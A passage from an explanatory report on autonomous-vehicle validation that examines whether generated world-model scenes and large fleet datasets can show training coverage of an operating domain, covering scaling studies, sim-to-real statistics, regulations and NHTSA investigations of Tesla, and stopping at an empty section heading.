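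## Can computer-generated driving scenes count as evidence of coverage?

The taxi's developer lacked 165 clips of pedestrians crossing a main road in heavy rain at night. Until recently, it had to wait for those conditions to record them. It can now generate the clips with a *world model*, a generative model whose driving scenes respond to what the car does, and could fill that cell of the grid within a day. How much evidence of coverage the clips provide depends on how the developer uses them and how it has checked the world model.

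### From a prompt to a camera frame

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report from June, describes one such model in detail. NVIDIA started from Cosmos, its general video generator, and trained it further on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. The result runs in a loop with a driving model and a conventional simulator called AlpaSim:

1. The driving model receives the latest camera frames and chooses a path.
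2. AlpaSim moves the car and the other road users, then draws a bare sketch of the scene, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles.
3. OmniDreams starts from random noise and removes it in a few steps, until it has video frames that fit the sketch, a text prompt such as "night, heavy rain" and the frames before them.
4. The driving model receives the new frames, and the loop repeats.

In NVIDIA's tests, each pass generated about half a second of video, and AlpaSim kept every road user on its chosen path until the pass ended. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time, so it cannot react to a pedestrian's hesitation until the next pass.

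Waymo announced its World Model, adapted from Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3, in February 2026. Engineers can change the car's driving actions, for example to see what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also change the scene layout by moving other road users or altering the roads and traffic lights. Text prompts let them change the weather or time of day, or request an entirely new scene. The examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo argues that Genie 3 learned from a wide enough range of videos to show situations the fleet never met. The announcement has no figures on how closely driving in these scenes matches driving on the road.

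Wayve has built three generations of a similar model. *Wayve announces first generative AI model for autonomous driving* (The Engineer, 2023) covers the first, and *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (Wayve, 2025) covers the second. The company designed the third to evaluate end-to-end systems, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025).

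| Model | Trained on | Steered by |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-1, October 2023 | About 4,700 hours of British driving | Video, text, driving action |
| GAIA-2, March 2025 | Driving in Britain, the US and Germany | The car's motion, other road users, environment, road features |
| Waymo World Model, February 2026 | Genie 3's videos, then Waymo's own data | Driving action, scene layout, text |
| OmniDreams, June 2026 | Cosmos's videos, then about 21,000 hours of driving | Sketch of the scene (including the car's path), text, first frame |

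Developers also use an older technique that builds a 3D model of the street from a recorded drive. Software renders the model from slightly different positions to show, for example, what the car would have seen a metre further left. The images are trustworthy near the recorded path because they come from real measurements. Further away they blur or break up, because the sensors never captured what belongs there. A world model fills such gaps with learned guesses, so it can produce things that were never recorded, such as an elephant, but its output also needs more checking.

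### Three uses that need different proof

Developers use generated scenes to train a driving model, to find its failures and to estimate how often it fails. The proof needed differs in each case:

| Use | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Adding training data | A model trained with the generated clips does better on real examples of the condition |
| Finding failures | A failure found in a generated scene could also happen on a real road |
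| Estimating how often the car fails | The scenes occur in realistic proportions, and the car fails in them about as often as in reality |

A generated clip with unrealistic clouds may still help teach a network to brake, and a failure in an implausible scene only wastes some of an engineer's time. But when developers use generated scenes to estimate a failure rate, any error in that estimate goes directly into the safety case.

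### Generated clips as training data

Published tests support the first use, with modest gains. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) generated videos from labelled maps and object positions, using a language model to write varied prompts and a VLM to discard poor results. The videos need no new labelling because each follows a map that already has labels. In fog, adding these clips improved the lane-detection score by 2.4 per cent, even when training already included 20,000 real clips.

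*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested whether generated images can replace recordings from a region where the developer has none. The images came from a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the region. It trained two object detectors, DETR3D and PETR, on different mixtures of data and scored them from 0 to 100.

| Training data | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings from elsewhere | 39.98 | 50.59 |
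| Generated images only | 45.50 | 49.07 |
| Real recordings from elsewhere plus generated images | 51.02 | 55.79 |
| Real recordings from the target region | 48.83 | 55.23 |

Training on generated images alone worked better than training on recordings from elsewhere for one detector and worse for the other. Training on a mixture of the two worked better than either alone for both detectors, and slightly better than training on real recordings from the region. A developer moving from Arizona to Hamburg could make good use of that result if it had a detailed digital model of Hamburg.

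Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, studied planning instead of detection. They took front-camera videos of rare events such as roadworks and generated only the missing side and rear views, so the events themselves were real. They then trained Alpamayo R1 on the results and tested it in simulated driving. Its average score rose from 0.534 to 0.716 after training on 10,000 randomly chosen real examples. Adding the rare events raised it to 0.748 with generated views and 0.764 with real views. Ordinary real data accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement from 0.534 to 0.748. The further gain from adding rare events with generated views was two-thirds of the gain with real views.

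The collision rate also fell, from 11.1 per cent to zero. But the reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 18 scenes, in which 11.1 per cent is two crashes. When Liu and colleagues added generated views from a second source of rare events, the score stayed at 0.748 and there was apparently one crash.

The best argument for generated training data may be narrow. *M4World* (2026) reports that engineers adapted a world model with a few clips of a truck hauling trees, a vehicle their detector handled badly. Adding 500 generated clips to 50,000 real ones improved detection of the truck without harming ordinary detection.

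None of this shows that generated clips should count towards the minimum of 200 in the taxi's grid. The tests measure improvement on the condition, and adding clips is only a means to that. The taxi's developer could generate the 165 missing crossings and keep the 35 real ones out of training as a test. But with only 35 test clips, a drop from seven failures to three could easily be chance, so the developer would still have to send cars out in the rain, if only to check the generated clips.

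### Snow that looks right and behaves wrong

The main objection to using generated scenes as evidence of coverage is circularity. The developer generates snow because it lacks recordings of snow, but the generator also learned about snow from recordings, and nobody knows whether it had enough. NVIDIA's summary of the OmniDreams data gives hours, clips and countries, but not how many hours show snow or fog. NVIDIA searched for rare weather and gave it extra weight in training, which helps, but the model learned "snow" from whatever videos a Qwen VLM captioned as snow. The model also builds on Cosmos, whose general training video raises the same provenance problem as a pretrained VLM.

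Generated clips can also fill the empty cells of the classical grid, which are its most informative part. A developer with a world model can request 10,000 clips of black ice and get them, even if the model's training data contained no ice. The clip count then reflects only what the developer requested, and hazards that nobody listed, such as the umbrella, are still missing.

A convincing image may also come with the wrong physics. In OmniDreams, a text prompt changes how the scene looks but not its geometry, and a separate physics service computes the car's movement. Suppose the taxi is doing 50 km/h with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and an engineer changes the prompt from "dry" to "snow" but forgets to update the physics. The snow may look perfect, but with a grip coefficient of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, full braking stops the taxi in 14 metres and the test passes. On packed snow, with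 a coefficient of about 0.2, the taxi would need 49 metres and would hit the pedestrian.

The behaviour of other drivers raises the same problem. A generated scene can take the paths of other road users from a real recording. If an engineer turns a recording of a dry afternoon into a snowstorm this way, the surrounding cars keep their dry-weather speeds and gaps. Xu and colleagues likewise warn that generated data need careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic.

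*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that steering a scene generator towards danger may produce implausible crashes, or many versions of the same few, because the steering rewards a measurable stand-in for danger. A driving model can then improve on generated hazards without becoming safer on the road. The survey finds no standard way to measure how well generated scenes cover rare events, how realistic they are or how much they improve safety.

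NVIDIA has also turned OmniDreams into a driving model and considers it promising to train the simulator and the driving model jointly. The simulator could then have the same blind spots as the driving model, just as Waymo's Critic may share those of Waymo's driving model.

### Using generated scenes only to find faults

One reply is to accept the objection and use generated scenes to find possible failures rather than to show coverage. If a car hits a pedestrian in a generated scene, an engineer can look at the scene, decide whether it could happen, and then stage it on a test track. The generator's coverage doesn't affect that judgement. Waymo uses simulation this way to look for rare events before its cars meet them, such as a vehicle cutting across three freeway lanes. It also warns that simulations may "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations and considers driverless miles irreplaceable.

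Generated faults also depend on someone imagining the scene. NVIDIA found that painting an unusual object, such as an animal, into the first frame often caused artefacts, because the sketch had no box where the picture showed an object. It trained a variant with some boxes randomly removed, which kept such objects moving plausibly. An engineer can now test the taxi with a cow on the road, but still has to think of that case first.

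Real tests are expensive, so engineers have to choose which generated failures to check in reality. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) proposes a method that combines many runs on a cheap stand-in system with a few on the target system. For each candidate scenario, the method uses similar scenarios to estimate how far the two systems' results differ, and corrects the stand-in's result accordingly. Engineers then test the target system on the scenarios where the corrected estimate suggests a failure.

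Under this narrow use, finding no faults proves very little. If a car drives through a thousand generated snow scenes without a crash, it may be good at driving in snow, or the generator may be producing easy scenes.

### Checking whether the images are realistic

To claim more, a developer has to test the generator itself. A common measure is Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares statistical features of generated and real clips. A lower score means a closer match. On 20-second runs, the FVD of OmniDreams rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, so its video became less like real footage. Far from the recorded path, however, OmniDreams' video looked much more like real video than NuRec's did. NuRec is NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator.

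FVD measures whether a scene looks typical, and it can miss a faint pedestrian. A better check for driving is to run a perception network on the generated frames and see whether it finds the objects in the sketch. NVIDIA did this with a vehicle detector, which scored 0.400 on the final model's video and 0.378 on video from an earlier stage that was too slow for live use. The comparison includes no score on real video, so it ranks the two versions but does not show how much realism either has lost.

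NVIDIA also tested whether the choice of simulator affects how driving models are judged, by running four models through 501 scenes in both NuRec and OmniDreams. The ranking by total incidents was the same in both, and NVIDIA calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. That overstates the result, because NuRec is itself a simulator. Three of the four models were also the same Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and the fourth, which ranked best, was the driving model NVIDIA had made from OmniDreams. The test counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path, where a generator has to make up the least. The result suggests that a developer can use OmniDreams to choose between versions of a model, but it does not show how often any of them would crash.

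*From Generation to Simulation*, an August 2026 survey of world models, lists a growing number of benchmarks, including World-in-World, whose main lesson is that visual quality is not the same as task success.

### A worked example with 400 paired scenes

The third reply is to drive the same scene in reality and in simulation and compare the results. Suppose the taxi fails in 2 per cent of a million generated scenes, where "fails" might mean braking too late. The developer then takes 400 scenes that the taxi has driven on the road, chosen at random, and simulates each of them:

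| | Fails in simulation | Passes in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in reality** | 4 | 12 |
| **Passes in reality** | 4 | 380 |

The simulator missed 12 real failures and invented 4. The developer corrects the simulated rate by the average difference:

corrected rate = 2% + (12 − 4) / 400 = 2% + 2% = 4%

The true rate is therefore probably about twice what the simulator showed. To find the uncertainty, we can score each pair +1 if the taxi failed only in reality, −1 if it failed only in simulation and 0 otherwise. The scores average 0.02, with a variance of 16/400 − 0.02² = 0.0396. The standard error is √(0.0396/400), or about 1 percentage point, so the 95 per cent range is 4 per cent plus or minus about 2 points. Generating a billion scenes instead of a million would barely change that range, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 400 pairs.

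The 400 real drives alone had 16 failures, which also gives a failure rate of 4 per cent with a standard error of about 1 point, so the million generated scenes did not improve the estimate in this example.

The calculation is a simple case of the method in *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford. *Sim2Val* multiplies the simulated results by a factor β, chosen to make the error as small as possible. For the taxi the best β is about 0.47, and the simulations are then worth about 50 extra real drives. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results, which is only about 0.33 for the taxi. With many more simulations than pairs, the variance of the estimate shrinks to (1 − ρ²) times what the real drives alone would give.

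In Luo and colleagues' tests at intersections, the closest distance to another vehicle in simulation correlated almost perfectly with the distance measured in real drives (ρ = 0.995). With 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 further simulations, they estimated the average closest distance as precisely as they could have with 807 real drives. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and simulation hardly helped until they trained a small model to correct it.

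The driving result came from a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, and it concerned an average. Luo and colleagues state that the method does not yet handle rare extremes and assumes the scenes are a random sample of the driving to be judged. Clips selected by triggers would not be such a sample.

The limit is clearest for rare failures. If the taxi passed all 400 scenes both in reality and in simulation, the developer could be 95 per cent confident only that the simulator misses real failures in fewer than about 0.75 per cent of scenes. Showing that it misses them in fewer than one in a million would take about 3 million pairs without a miss, and 3 million real drives without a failure would show that the taxi itself fails that rarely, with no simulator at all. No pair exists for the tornado or the elephant. Pairing can validate a generator only in conditions the cars have driven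 in, but the developer wanted the generator for conditions they haven't.

Teams can also compare the road and simulated rates without pairing scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25 per cent). Confidence in the simulator is about 0.83, below the required 0.95, so a safety argument can't yet rely on the simulator.

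### What regulators accept

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence for driverless vehicles. Its principles for judging whether a "virtual toolchain" is credible cover five areas: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what skill its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating domain. The manufacturer has to validate the toolchain against real measurements and document the data it used. The principles set no general threshold for accuracy, so the manufacturer proposes its measures and the authority judges them.

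UN Regulation No. 185 also counts simulation as evidence. With a simulator based on equations of motion, an engineer can justify simulating conditions slightly beyond those measured, since the equations for braking are the same at 60 km/h as at 50. A world model has no such equations, and its accuracy in light rain is weak evidence of its accuracy in a downpour. A manufacturer that wants credit for generated scenes in heavy rain would therefore need real measurements from heavy rain, so the coverage question also applies to the data used to validate the simulator.

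No regulator appears to have settled how to evaluate generative simulators. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model in safety-critical use. Wayve says that tests in GAIA-3 mirror real-world results, but this is the company's claim about its own product. According to EVMagz, Wayve and the University of Warwick are investigating whether models such as GAIA-3 can be used in formal safety evaluation, through a project called DriveSafeSim that has British government funding.

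## Does enough fleet data make a stated operating domain unnecessary?

Engineers can trust generated snow only where they have real snow to compare it with. A developer with a large fleet might therefore prefer to record so much real driving that every cell of the grid fills up without planning. Some developers question whether the grid is needed at all. If one network has learned from billions of kilometres in many countries and all kinds of weather, a list of the conditions it can handle may seem like a formality.

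### What the companies claim

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. All three say the networks can reason much as people do, and Wayve argues that they adapt more easily to new cities. The Business Times' *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* reports that Tesla, whose supervised system already runs in several European countries, has said the software is up to 10 times safer than human drivers.

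The best evidence that enough fleet data could make a stated operating domain unnecessary is that networks can combine things they learned separately. Zheng and colleagues removed two of their 23 types of driving from the training set: steering round an obstacle on a highway, and waiting to turn. With 50,000 training examples, the model planned worse in these situations than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, the gap narrowed sharply, and the model handled the highway obstacle better than some situations it had trained on. Zheng and colleagues think it learned to drive fast and to steer round obstacles at low speed, then combined the two.

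If this holds generally, the taxi's developer needs data on snow and on night driving, but perhaps not on all 165 combinations. However, Zheng and colleagues left out manoeuvres, not weather, and they compared the planned paths with recordings instead of letting the model drive.

Waymo agrees that scale helps, and says in its August 2026 post that fewer, larger models benefit from the same scaling laws as large language models. But it says a driverless car also needs cameras, lidar and radar together, detailed maps, and a separate onboard layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had found purely end-to-end designs "not able to meet our safety bar" in a service as large as its own.

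Neither the interview nor the post gives figures for that comparison, so outsiders can't check it. Waymo also has a commercial interest. Axios points out that the industry standards Waymo wants favour a company with its head start.

### The price of the next per cent

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how planning error changes with the amount of training data. Researchers from NVIDIA and three universities trained a small end-to-end network on ten datasets, each twice as large as the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The recordings came from more than 10 countries, and the training and test regions did not overlap. The network received one front-camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction such as an upcoming turn. It planned the next three seconds, and the error was the distance between the car's planned and actual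 positions at the end of that time.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours | Hours a larger network needed to match the 8,192-hour result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | 2,970 |
| Changing lanes | 3% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | 1,815 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | 2,597 |
| All | 100% | 0.936 m | 0.912 m | about 3,000 |

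The last doubling reduced the overall error by 2.6 per cent. The error for turns was still about twice as large as the error for keeping the lane.

Naumann and colleagues fitted a curve to the overall results, with x for the hours of training data and the error scaled so that the worst result, at 16 hours, is about 1:

error(x) = 0.543 + 1.358 × x^(−0.396)

The first number, 0.543, is a floor that the error approaches but never goes below, however many hours the developer adds. At 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of 0.543 + 0.0383 = 0.5813. More data can shrink only the 0.0383, which is 6.6 per cent of the total, so unlimited data would reduce this network's error by at most 6.6 per cent.

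Getting close to the floor takes far more data. From 8,192 hours, a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000, and 5 per cent about 273,000, or 33 times the original data. These estimates may be too low, because when the team fitted the curve to only the smaller datasets, it predicted that 4,793 hours would reach the error that actually took 8,192.

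However, the floor is a limit of the network, not of driving itself. With a larger image encoder, which raised the total from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters, the team needed about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller network's best result. A developer that enlarges the model along with the data can therefore expect a gain of more than 6.6 per cent. *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example of increasing the data alone. NVIDIA kept the model and the number of training steps fixed and went from 500,000 clips to 2 million, and the error fell from 0.880 to 0.874 metres, or 0.7 per cent.

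Choosing which data to add greatly reduces how much is needed. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) beat other selection methods with up to 80 per cent less data, and Xu and colleagues want the field to move from data quantity to data value. But Dimlioglu and colleagues first divide the dataset into domains, then estimate how much each one would improve the model's driving scores. This more efficient way to scale therefore still depends on sorting data by domain, which scale alone was supposed to make unnecessary.

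### Rural roads, at night, in snow

Naumann and colleagues also published the mix of conditions in their recordings, which few developers do. About 5 per cent of the driving was on snow or ice, 9 per cent at night and 4 per cent on rural roads. If these conditions were independent of one another, the share with all three would be

0.05 × 0.09 × 0.04 = 0.00018

and 8,192 hours would contain about 1.5 hours of rural driving at night on snow or ice. That is about 265 clips of 20 seconds, and only about five minutes of it would be turns. The true amount could be higher, since snow falls in the season with the longest nights, or lower, if crews stayed at home in bad weather.

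The data mix stayed the same at every size, so doubling the data doubles the number of snowy rural nights without raising their share. The network could get worse on all of those nights while the overall error kept falling. The curves are for manoeuvres, so they don't show how the network performed in snow or in the dark.

The best argument that enough fleet data makes a stated operating domain unnecessary is that a car fleet is much larger than this. If Tesla's fleet has driven 9 billion miles under supervision at an average of 30 mph, it has driven for 300 million hours. If its mix of conditions matched NVIDIA's, about 54,000 of those hours would be on snowy rural roads at night. No published scaling study comes near that size, so none can rule out that something changes at that scale. But training can have used only the driving data that the cars' triggers selected.

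### When the model has to drive

The errors in the table come from open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator, where its steering affects what happens next. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated highway routes with little traffic and measured the average distance before the car left the road. This distance rose with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km. The other 7,936 hours made the planned paths more accurate but did not increase the distance.

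The team attributes part of this to a known weakness of imitation. Human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of a highway, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back to the middle. After a small mistake, the model is in a position it never saw in training, and it makes a larger one. More recordings of good driving add little, because they too stay in the middle of the lane. The team also altered the training images to look more like the simulator's and enlarged the planning part of the network, but neither helped. The test was narrow and the network saw no past frames, so the 1 km result is weak evidence about any commercial system.

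Zheng and colleagues found a milder version of this in 2024 with ONE-Drive. In open-loop tests, error was proportional to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of examples, so each doubling of the data cut error by about 12 per cent. They then let the models drive in 100 scenes rebuilt from recordings. Navigation and efficiency scores kept rising with more data. Safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 examples (roughly 1,500 to 5,300 hours). The score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly. Zheng and colleagues say the two tests were not fully aligned, so part of the difference may come from the scenes.

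Waymo reported the opposite in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers to train 84 models with between 0.9 and 118 million parameters. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted what up to eight road users would do over the next 11 seconds. With ten times the computation, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and was trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

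They then adapted the models to plan for the Waymo car and ran each in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures kept falling as computation grew. A curve with a floor again fit the results better, and the team thinks the floor may reflect the limited dataset, overlapping examples or simplified input. They warn that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a law for driving performance.

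In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined what driving models learn from additional data. They trained one model to imitate recorded driving, on up to 80,000 nine-second scenes, and another by reinforcement learning, on up to 10,000. The imitation model's results in simulation levelled off after about 20,000 scenes (50 hours). The team then used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers, to test whether those numbers could be used to predict where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later.

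With more data, the models became better at ignoring distant vehicles but did not learn to pick out nearby vehicles that were approaching. Before collisions, the probe's signal for the area around the car became strong only in the last second, which is too late because the taxi needs about two seconds to stop from 50 km/h. Performance also dropped when the team removed all other vehicles from the scene, though an empty road should be easier. More data reduced this drop but did not eliminate it.

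Correcting a model's internal prediction about another vehicle, or altering it to create a conflict, changed the planned path in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model and 37 of 58 for the other. The models could often use a good prediction but did not form it in time. The probes divide the surroundings into 12.5-metre squares, so they may miss finer detail in the models' predictions. The scenes also excluded traffic lights.

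### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Largest dataset | What the model receives | Result when the model drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Camera image | Flat after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Camera images and lidar | Safety gains slow after about 1,500 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Positions of road users, lanes and traffic lights | Failures keep falling |
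| Jeon and colleagues, imitation model | About 200 hours | Positions of vehicles and a map | Levels off after about 50 hours |

Later papers have obscured this disagreement by misreporting the earlier results. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites Naumann and colleagues as finding steady gains in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, and Baniodeh and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues as finding a power law in both. The original papers report the opposite for closed-loop tests.

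Baniodeh and colleagues attribute their result to Waymo having changed only the scale of the model, whereas earlier studies that found no link between open-loop and closed-loop scores had compared different models. Their explanation fits work such as *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025), which found that some models with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters drove as well as larger ones or better. The explanation does not account for the plateau in Naumann's or Zheng's results, because both teams kept the model design fixed while adding data.

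How much a planner gains from more data probably depends on the form of its output. Suppose half of all drivers pass a parked van and half wait behind it. A single-path planner, which learns to output the one path closest to all recordings, may creep out halfway, which no driver did. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared this kind of planner with a diffusion planner, which generates one plausible path from random noise, in the CARLA simulator. The single-path planner's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes. The diffusion planner did worse at first but kept improving up to the largest dataset, where it did much better. Naumann's model outputs a single path, and Zheng and colleagues describe their method as a form of averaging. Waymo's model samples 128 possible futures and picks one that resembles the others, with an adjustment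 for progress.

What a model learns from each clip may also matter. *DriveVLA-W0* studies how the scaling curve changes when a model also learns to predict the upcoming scene, which gives it much more to learn from than the recorded path alone.

The input matters most for the operating domain. Waymo's models received positions and lanes that other software had already extracted from the sensor data, and rain, glare and darkness cause most problems before that point. So although Waymo's results are the best evidence that driving keeps improving with scale, they provide little evidence about driving in bad weather. The models in the two camera-based studies also had to handle a simulator's images, which may explain part of their plateau.

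### Driving in places the model hasn't seen

Developers who say one model drives everywhere need to show how well it drives in places missing from its training data. The standard benchmark for planning on recorded scenes, NAVSIM, does not test this. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6 per cent of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They re-split the recordings so that training and test places did not overlap, retrained four models, and compared the original and retrained versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on these scenes, but the original had often trained on other drives through the same places.

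| Model | Score, trained on the original division | Score, trained without the test places | Scenes with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

The score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the planned path leaves the road or comes too close to other objects. The models with sensors lost only 3.4 to 6.1 points on average, but for two of them the share of scenes that failed completely roughly doubled. Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points suggests roughly how much comes from other differences between the two training sets.

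The original version of DiffusionDrive led by 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, but by only 0.7 points elsewhere. Two of the models drew parts of the road that no camera could see. They were memorizing the places, and continued to after Poh and colleagues removed the map-learning part of the training.

Leaving out a whole city reduced performance more. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, DiffusionDrive and LTF lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier removed Pittsburgh too and found no loss for DrivoR, using partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues did not test whether their result holds on such scenes, so the disagreement is unresolved.

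*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for a harder move, from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. SparseDrive, an end-to-end model trained only on Boston recordings, had a path error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. Its collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent. The Boston figures may be too favourable, because the usual nuScenes split also has heavy overlap between training and test locations.

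A model can need to adapt to a new city even when the driving side stays the same. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved a model from Boston to Pittsburgh, and it improved substantially after practising in a simulation of Pittsburgh against other simulated drivers. The gain was about as large as for models moved between cities with different driving sides. Junctions, lane layouts and traffic density differ enough between two American cities to affect how well a model drives.

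This helps developers, since the model needed no recordings of human drivers in the new city. They may also need less data from their own drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of observations of other road users improved their models about as much as two to three miles of a safety driver's own driving. All of those observations came from Waymo's own cars, though, so nobody has shown that the ratio holds for other footage. Either way, the developer has to name the target city before the model can train there, and a named city is already part of an operating domain.

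A fleet that has driven every street would meet few new places. The memorization that Poh and colleagues found would then help, as long as the streets stay the same. When roadworks move a lane, a network that predicts the road layout from memory may predict the old one. Waymo also relies on stored information about streets, but it uses a map that engineers can inspect and update, while an end-to-end network has no list of the places it has memorized.

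### Where the driverless cars go

The limits companies place on their own services are a practical test of how far they trust large amounts of fleet data. Waymo uses detailed maps to start its validation in a city, so that it can carry riders without a driver from the first trip. Tesla sells supervised driving across the United States, but its paid robotaxi service had reached only parts of Texas and Florida by September 2026. The Business Times describes the service as limited and says some of the cars had human backup drivers. On 3 September Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, to the service in Austin.

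These limits do not prove that Tesla doubts its software, because a robotaxi service also needs permits, cleaning and charging. European and Chinese rules also limit where automated cars may drive, regardless of the developer's data. The backup drivers are harder to explain as a business decision, because the main saving of a robotaxi is not having to pay a driver.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that no public information suggests Tesla is close to deploying such a system safely across the wide range of conditions that a car without controls would have to handle. Former Tesla employees who had trained the software said it still struggled with basic manoeuvres. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in automated-vehicle safety, said in the same report that Tesla could certify the Cybercab as compliant itself and put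 large numbers on the road, and that regulators might need years to settle whether it complies.

NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 Cybercabs within hours of the launch. The audit concerns how Tesla decided that the cars meet federal equipment rules, not which conditions they can drive in.

### Glare, fog and dust

Defect investigations show what happens in conditions that a fleet with billions of miles of driving has certainly recorded many times, such as low sun. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 Teslas. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. The website still described the investigation as current in October.

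快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American website Electrek, adds that the crashes happened in glare, fog or airborne dust. It says that on 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla had announced in May 2021 that it was removing the front radar from two models. NHTSA also asked about 15 marketing statements, including a claim that the system can drive in a blizzard. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

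The nine crashes suggest a limit that more recordings can't remove, though nine in such a large fleet don't show that the system is worse than human drivers in fog. If glare has washed a pedestrian out of the camera image, training on more washed-out images won't recover the missing detail. As Thirumalai told Axios, "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". The remedy is then another sensor, a lower speed, or a rule that the system must hand over control or stop.

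NHTSA is examining that rule to find out whether Tesla's software detects when its cameras can no longer see well enough, and whether it warns the driver properly. To build such a warning, Tesla must decide how much glare or dust is too much, and that threshold is a boundary of the operating domain, whether or not anyone calls it one. In a car without a steering wheel, the software would have to act on the threshold without a driver's help.

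A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million Teslas and more than 50 reports of traffic violations, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. Red lights and lane markings are among the most common things in any driving log, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause. Training by imitation could be a better explanation, since Zheng and colleagues found that models don't reliably learn traffic rules from recorded paths.

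On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators have not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends. In 2021 American regulators began investigating Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles, and in 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve how they check that drivers are paying attention. If investigators confirm the driver's account from the car's logs, a shortage of recordings is unlikely to explain the crash, because Tesla has known about this kind of crash for years.

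## What can a safety argument rest on if training coverage cannot be shown?

Neither a larger fleet nor generated scenes can show that a model's training covered its operating domain. A developer may answer that they don't need to show this if the finished car passes tests in every condition in the stated domain. This is a serious argument, since even training clips from every condition were only indirect evidence of how the car would drive.

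### What the tests would have to provide

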